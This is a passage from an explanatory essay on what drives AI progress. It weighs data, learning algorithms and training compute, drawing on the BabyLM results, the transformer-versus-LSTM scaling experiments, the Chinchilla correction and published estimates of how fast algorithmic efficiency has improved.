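Byrnes divides a similar gain quite differently. Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), can now spend about $73 to train a model that beats the 2019 GPT-2 on the 22 DataComp-LM tasks. GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. He thinks learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correction that led to Chinchilla. The largest improvement he lists is a factor of two or three from mixture-of-experts models, which use only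 some of their parameters for each token.

Both divisions are rough, and Byrnes offers his only as a plausibility check. Much of the difference probably arises because Gundlach used only HellaSwag, while Byrnes used a broad set of tasks. Gundlach himself finds the data position more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The first claim therefore looks right for predicting ordinary text with a small model, but the speedrun does little to support it for the benchmarks people usually mean when they talk about progress.

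### How much text a learner needs

The second claim usually starts from a comparison with people. A child takes in perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or ten thousand times as many, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Models seem to learn little from each sentence. Brunborg cites research in which a single exposure to a fact barely changed a model, and further training erased most of the effect. His lookup table compensates for this weakness.

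The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, facts from several professions and a lot of programming. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, is a narrower test of how much language a model can learn from the amount of text that a child gets. Entrants may use 100 million words, or 10 million in the harder version, including transcribed speech and children's stories. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2023) reported that the winning entries, which used a modified version of BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with easy text, mostly without success.

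In the 2024 contest, the best entry combined two objectives, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. No entry that added images to the text beat the organisers' baseline. Entries that used more compute generally did better, so compute can partly make up for having less text. The 2023 winners went through their small text collections hundreds of times, which no child does, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes.

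BabyLM mostly tests grammar and basic understanding, where the gap now looks small. It gives much less evidence about knowledge or reasoning. For prediction in general, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising) and averaging several models could match a standard recipe with about a fifth of the text. Q Labs now runs a "slowrun", which reverses the speedrun by fixing the data and allowing much more compute. These gains are useful but still small compared with a factor of ten thousand.

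One reply is that evolution did much of a person's "pretraining". But the size of the human genome limits how much knowledge evolution can have passed on. Its roughly three billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning, along with drives that direct attention to useful things. That would explain why people need so little text, but it would also support the idea that a much better learning algorithm exists.

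People also take in sight and sound. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives around two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this measure a child receives about as much data as there is in all the text used to train a large language model. However, much of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well without sight.

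Even if people learn far more efficiently than models, present methods might still reach AGI. Inefficient learning is a serious obstacle only where data is scarce, as in a new field of research or a company's private procedures. Trained models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without any change to their parameters. Much of the disagreement between the laboratories and the critics below is about how far this can replace the slower learning that does change parameters.

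### What the critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research". From about 2020, he said, companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results with scale, but text is finite and another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what models can do. He thinks the missing piece is generalisation. He compared a model to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but has worse prospects than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. He suggested that people benefit from something like a value function, an internal sense of whether things are going well long before the result is known.

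Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to see and move, but argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have better learning algorithms. This is the best answer to the argument from evolution, although old abilities such as spatial reasoning may help people learn new subjects. Sutskever said he had ideas about the solution but would not describe them, so outsiders can't judge whether it requires a new principle or only a better version of reinforcement learning.

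In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun made a more specific proposal for a system built around a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system would plan by searching for actions whose predicted results best meet its goals. The model should predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, because most details of a scene, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a version of this, V-JEPA 2, at Meta. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

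V-JEPA 2 supports LeCun's proposal, but it is still a transformer trained by self-supervised learning, with a different objective and a new source of data. Jack Morris could just as easily cite it as support for his view that the next leap will come from video or robots. LeCun has also been wrong about the limits of text. In January 2022 he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models answered such questions correctly within a year or so.

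François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, argues that it is a mistake to confuse skill with intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. With enough training data, a developer can give a system any level of skill at a task, so a high score on a familiar task is little evidence of intelligence. Chollet thinks AI needs to combine the pattern recognition of neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a new problem. In his test, ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

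OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC in 2024. In December of that year, an early version of o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76%, and 88% with far more compute. Chollet called this a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks and attributed it to a new method, not to scale. Models at first scored in single digits on a harder version of the test, released in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% in February 2026. A third version now tests models on small games whose rules the player has to discover. Chollet was right that larger models alone would not solve his first test quickly, but laboratories were able to add the missing idea to the language models they already had.

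In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models depend on knowledge that people have already written down, whereas human societies developed language, science and industry with nobody to copy. He thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. He expects it to need very little compute and not to rely on training data for its capabilities. Reinforcement learning already weakens the contrast, since it lets models discover solutions that no person wrote. Human societies also needed many thousands of years and billions of people, so their example does not show that one efficient learner could do the same quickly. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but AGI may not require it.

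## The case that computing scale leads

Many researchers credit most of the progress in AI to the growth of computing power. In their view, better data and algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can exploit more computation eventually outperform others by a wide margin.

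He argued that the available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake those built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

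Sutton objects to hand-coded knowledge, not to algorithms. He recommends search and learning, which are both kinds of algorithm, because they keep improving as compute grows. Inventing a more general learning method, as Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun hope to do, is consistent with his advice. Paying experts to demonstrate one skill after another is less consistent with it, because Sutton wants systems that can make discoveries rather than contain the ones people have already made.

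Sutton chose his own examples, but there is also some quantitative evidence. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each. Steady improvement required exponential growth in compute. These shares are hard to estimate precisely because programmers were improving their methods while computers were getting faster.

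### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Branwen took the model as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence comes from applying simple learning algorithms to varied experience at a sufficiently large scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but its design dated from early 2018 and it still learned by predicting the next token. Even so, it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, an ability OpenAI had not specifically trained it for.

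His explanation was that a network first learns whatever is easiest, such as memorising particular sums that appear in its training text. With enough varied text, memorising every sum would take up more of the network than learning to add, so training comes to favour the general method. A small model with little data never reaches that point.

In this account, compute helps only when combined with large amounts of varied data. GPT-3 also trained on much more text than GPT-2, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of compute. Still, Branwen was right that much larger models would be worth building.

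Statistical evidence from more recent models supports the scale position. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to their greater training compute. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in their data. Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Almost all of these models are transformers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the transformer itself contributed. To measure that, researchers have to train the design it replaced.

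### Small gains from most innovations

Epoch AI estimated that algorithms (in the broad sense that includes better data) made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues started from this estimate and tried to find the innovations responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern model with an older version. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

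| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gain is smaller than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components, but kept an Adam-type optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.4 times more efficient, but it was only 1.3 times more efficient. An old component probably works worse among new ones than in the model it was designed for, so testing components one at a time exaggerates their value. They also found that papers introducing a new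 method tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it.

At this small scale, the whole move from the older network design to the modern transformer gave a multiplier of 6.3. For changes they could not easily test, Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four gives about 60, which would have to be more than 350 times larger to explain Epoch AI's estimate.

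### An advantage that grows with compute

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was standard in language modelling before the transformer. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can access each earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on text from the same web dataset. They put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate and turned off dropout, a standard LSTM setting, which made results worse in this experiment. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that the training runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷.

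An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This ratio, the transformer's compute multiplier, roughly quadrupled as training compute increased, although neither design changed.

The multiplier grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to what remained. In a revised version of the paper, the remaining loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the remaining loss by 19% for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. To match the 19% cut, an LSTM needs about 24 times its previous compute, since 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. The multiplier thus grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase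 in the transformer's compute.

The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent. The smaller improvements made since 2017 therefore save roughly the same fraction of compute across the range of scales tested.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers make better use of long passages than LSTMs do, which is likely one reason for the transformer's better exponent. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so their experiments may understate this advantage. Transformers can also process all the tokens in a passage at once during training, while an LSTM has to take them in order, which leaves much of a modern processor idle. This benefit doesn't show up in a count of operations, but it made it practical to use more compute, in addition to the transformer's better use of each operation.

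### Extending the curve to the frontier

The largest training runs in the experiments were tiny compared with those of commercial models, so the headline results depend on extending the curve a long way. The two multipliers above are enough to show how this works. If the multiplier follows a power law, its exponent is ln(26/6.3) divided by ln(30), or about 0.42, and

multiplier ≈ 6.3 × (C/10¹⁵)^0.42.

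At 10²³ FLOP, this gives roughly 14,000. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total of 21,400 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, including the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

Small errors in the inputs have a large effect at that distance. In the table, the first multiplier stays at 6.3 and the second varies by a factor of 1.3 in each direction.

| Multiplier at 3 × 10¹⁶ | Exponent | At 10¹⁸ | At 10²¹ | At 10²³ |
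|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 66 | 690 | 3,300 |
| 26 (reported) | 0.42 | 110 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 190 | 5,900 | 58,000 |

An error of that size is quite possible. Ho reports that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. If so, the figure of 26 is itself an extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the transformer. The revised version of the paper gives multipliers of 7.9 and 29 instead of 6.3 and 26, and its estimate of the total gain up to 2023 is 3,360, about half the original 6,930. In its sensitivity tests, the gain ranges from 485 to 35,860, and in a wider test from 17 to 2.16 million.

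Estimates for intermediate scales offer a partial check. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's multiplier was about 91 at the frontier of 2017, where Epoch AI had estimated about 60. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolation may be somewhat high, but all three estimates are well above the 6.3 that Gundlach and colleagues found in their smallest comparison. It seems safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but not that it reached 10,000.

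The finding also applies only to the old LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues used a design available in 2012 and left out later variants. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared transformers with a modern descendant of the LSTM, which reached a lower loss for the same training compute. A network that reads text in order can evidently scale well. If nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have found another design that scaled well, though the modern LSTM came years after the transformer and its designers had the transformer as a benchmark.

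### The Chinchilla correction

The other large gain came from the change, described earlier, in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the size of this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 recommendations of Kaplan and colleagues.

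Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the two recipes are about equally good at around 10²⁰ FLOP and diverge at larger scales. The correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's estimate of the compute frontier in 2023, and by a factor of nearly 10 at its estimate for 2025. This gain comes from correcting a mistake that gets worse as models grow, not from a better exponent like the transformer's.

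This also helps explain why the correction came so late. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. Researchers corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter.

Together, the two changes account for most of the total in the original paper.

| Source of gain | 2023 frontier (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 2025 frontier (2 × 10²³ FLOP) |
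|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725 | 846 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | about 10 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 21,400 |

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer contributes 68% of the 2025 total and the Chinchilla correction about 23%. The transformer's figure grows slowly between the two columns because it is for a transformer trained with the mistaken recipe, which wastes more compute as scale increases. The second row shows the saving from correcting that recipe.

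The other innovations contribute little partly because they reduce the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale. A method that saves 30% in a small training run also saves 30% in the largest ones.

### Are other innovations scale-dependent?

The figure of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Forethought cites two studies that compared them with ordinary transformers. One estimated a multiplier of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the advantage grew with compute. Drawing on a study from January 2025, a reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post announcing the paper, puts the multiplier at about 3 when a model uses one-eighth of its parameters for each token and about 6 when it uses one thirty-second. To get the full benefit, a developer also has to train on three to six times as many tokens per active parameter.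 Older comparisons often trained both types of model on the same amount of text, which hid some of the gain.

Newer changes to the transformer can also bring larger gains as compute grows. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested starting with a shallower network and deepening it partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so extra layers may be more useful later. The method's multiplier rose from 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the researchers project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

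The multiplier for growing the network depends much less on scale than the transformer's lead over the LSTM does. With each tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier rises by about 12%, while the transformer's lead more than doubles. Chen and colleagues report that their largest model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute. Growing the network accounts for only a factor of 1.8, so other advances since 2020, including better training text, must account for the remaining factor of about 11.

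Experiments on small models can miss the value of methods that help only in large ones. Sanderson and colleagues tested several published innovations on a small model. Some, including rotary encoding, helped at every scale. Others, all changes to the attention mechanism, had no effect or made the small model slightly worse, although they are useful in large models.

### Dividing joint credit

When a method's benefit depends on scale, no one can say exactly how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from compute. Suppose a laboratory replaces an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP with a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times as much compute. On the figures above, an LSTM would need 26 times the transformer's compute to match it, or 780 times the original amount.

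If the laboratory first gives its LSTM 30 times more compute and then switches to a transformer, the switch contributes a factor of 26. If it switches first, the transformer contributes only 6.3, and the extra compute appears to contribute 124. The total gain is the same, but the transformer's share of the logarithmic gain is 49% in the first case and 28% in the second. The order determines whether a factor of about 4 is credited to the transformer or to compute, but the laboratory gains that factor only by making both changes.

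The gap widens over a larger range of compute. If the same power law is extended from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer's share could be anywhere between 7% and 34%. Economists use a convention called the Shapley value, which would produce a single number by averaging over the possible orders. But nothing in the experiments requires this convention, and another would give a different number.

It is easier to say what would have happened without each factor. Forethought compares the paper's total gain of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155 if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the measured algorithmic progress therefore depended on the growth in compute, but that growth would have achieved much less without the transformer, so neither factor deserves all of the credit.

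The choice of baseline also affects how fast algorithms appear to improve. Byrnes imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold over the next seven years, a study that uses LSTMs as its baseline would report a tenfold algorithmic improvement, even though no new algorithms appeared in that time. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency at the compute frontier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

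The distinction matters for forecasts because AI systems trying to improve themselves with a fixed supply of chips could not achieve gains that appear only as compute grows.

### What the experiments leave out

The experiments leave considerable room for error even within pretraining. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have hardly tried with large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of plain gradient descent, which long seemed much worse than Adam for transformers until researchers found that very small batches and a few other adjustments removed most of the difference. Earlier scaling studies also disagree. One found that transformers had a better exponent than LSTMs in speech processing, while another found little difference between several designs in machine translation.

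Data is a larger omission. Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets, so the 6,930-fold total includes no gain from better ones. They suggest that most common web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, but they also cite a tenfold gain reported for the best DataComp-LM dataset. Epoch AI's estimate is 22,000, which leaves a factor of only about three for data, longer passages and everything else the paper omits, so Byrnes finds the match suspiciously close. Either the extrapolated gains are too high or Epoch AI's estimate is too low, and the wide range in the revised version makes it quite plausible that the gains are too high.

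The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering out poor text helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. That would support the scale position, and it fits Apple's finding that the best share of text to keep rises with compute. The paper's claim applies less well to synthetic text, which adds material.

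The paper also does not directly address post-training, which has dominated progress since the period it covers. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning may depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can strengthen the successful attempts, and small models often solve none. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's compute multiplier changes with scale, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

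The most serious difficulty for the scale position is that models have sometimes improved when training compute grew little. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, observes that this had happened over the previous year. An advantage that grows with compute cannot explain such gains, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause. Defenders of the scale position could reply, probably correctly, that laboratories also need compute to run experiments and generate synthetic data. But compute then has a different role, as a tool for finding better data and algorithms, and the LSTM experiments provide no evidence about how important that role is.

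## How fast efficiency has improved, judged from published models

Controlled experiments can test only a few innovations at a time, and mostly in small models. Other researchers study released models. They record how much compute each model took to train, when it came out and how well it performs, and estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. This method captures every improvement, including those that laboratories keep secret. The central estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Most of the researchers call this "algorithmic progress", but their figures cover all software progress, including better data.

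### Fitting a scaling law that includes time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took the Chinchilla scaling law and added the passage of time:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are fitted constants. If both are positive, a later model with the same number of parameters and tokens performs as if it were larger and had trained on more text. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

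"Algorithmic progress in language models" collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use. It measured performance by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. It compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, g + h is about 0.99, which means that effective compute grew 2.7-fold a year at fixed training compute, or equivalently that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

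Epoch AI's figure of a 22,000-fold gain, cited earlier, comes from this rate. It covers 2014 to 2023, when the compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold, so on a logarithmic scale compute contributed 58% of the growth in effective compute. The 22,000 is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows a gain even half that size.

The method comes from an earlier study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a similar formula to networks that classify ImageNet photographs, and tried to separate the effects of compute, the number of training images and algorithms. They divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change.

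| Change | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

The share of improvement credited to data depends heavily on which models are compared. It is zero for AlexNet and ResNet-50 because both were trained on the same number of photographs. The formula counts every photograph equally, so any gain from better images or labels is credited to algorithms. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months.

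When Ho and colleagues applied Shapley values to language models, scale had a larger lead, accounting for 60 to 95% of the gains. For example, between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, larger models contributed 49% of the gains, more text 32% and greater efficiency 19%.

### Newer measures of capability

Perplexity is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most individual benchmarks soon become too easy to track further progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Epoch AI now uses a rescaled version as its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

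They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same data and methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To produce the same rise without better software, compute would have to grow about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

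That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20-fold a year. When k is lower, compute seems to help less, so the fit attributes more of the improvement to software. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so on these figures software produced slightly more than half of the rise. This seems to conflict with Mertens and colleagues, who attribute most of the gain at the frontier to compute. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their starting point. They calculate a 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute from Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, to GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. At fivefold a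 year, frontier compute would have grown only about 13-fold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

They estimate that the software progress all developers shared was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. That looks negligible compared with 5,000-fold, but not compared with 13-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar figure from a different measure. METR's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Using the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 model families, they estimated that a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Horizons have doubled every seven months, which would require compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year if nothing else improved. Compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a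 software gain of about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 2-fold to 37-fold).

### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed score

The other method needs no formula for how compute affects performance. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model to reach it, then lists each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line fitted to these models' compute over time shows how fast the compute requirement falls.

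Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used an early version of this method in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.67 months for 88%. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a high enough score, so a demanding target can make progress look arbitrarily fast.

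Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. The median rate across target scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. Rates for individual targets ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he estimates 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

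As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. That equals an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year, although the newer model also reasons at length before answering, so it uses more compute each time it runs.

Scher says that he measures catching up, meaning how fast developers can reproduce an existing capability with little compute. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the leading model's output. Neither advantage helps a developer trying to surpass the best existing model, so progress at the frontier may be slower. The data of Mertens and colleagues fit this distinction. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most a little over two years, or at least sixfold a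 year. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The same dataset thus supports annual rates of 3.5-fold, 6-fold and 60-fold, depending on what one measures.

| Study | Evidence | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity of 231 language models | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
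| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Length of software tasks | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models | about 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Least compute at fixed scores | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range from 3-fold to 60-fold. It warns that efficiency gains may eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. How soon this could happen depends on the rate. The compute needed for a given model falls to a hundredth in just over four years at 3-fold a year, and in less than 14 months at 60-fold. The catch-up rate is the relevant one here, because a government would worry about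 anyone reproducing a dangerous model, not only the leading laboratory.

### Biases in the estimates

In their formula, Ho and colleagues assume that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year, but Mertens and colleagues found wide differences in efficiency even between models from the same company. After adjusting for release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

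Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains why this could distort the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and underestimates software progress. The fit overestimates progress if better methods let a laboratory use less data. In his simulation, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

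Whitfill also suggests, in a calculation he calls a first pass, that the 2024 estimate of the rate of progress may be about nine times too high. Experiments with fixed methods put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so an exponent that is too low makes progress look too fast. But a correction that large is hard to believe. It would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, less than the 6.3-fold advantage of transformers over LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison. The two exponents also come from different formulas. The fixed-method experiments allow for an irreducible loss, while the preferred 2024 fit omits it, which tends to make the exponent smaller.

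Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis of the 38 benchmarks because the usual accounting leaves out the teacher model's compute. Including them changed the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold, but laboratories rarely disclose which models they distilled or how much synthetic data they used. Scher deliberately includes distilled models, which is reasonable for a study of how followers catch up, since they have access to other models' output.

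Trend lines drawn through a few record-holding models are very sensitive to single models. Scher's 30,000-fold figure comes from a target score that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because efficiency had improved that much in a week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, his weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the better summary of his results. In an even more extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

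Developers may target benchmarks in ways that raise scores without making models more useful in general. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that major laboratories had reported in their announcements with ones they had not. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This gives some reassurance that developers are not gaming particular tests. It does not rule out Millidge's broader point that developers train on the kinds of skill that benchmarks measure, because training data full of mathematics and code would raise scores on both groups of benchmarks.

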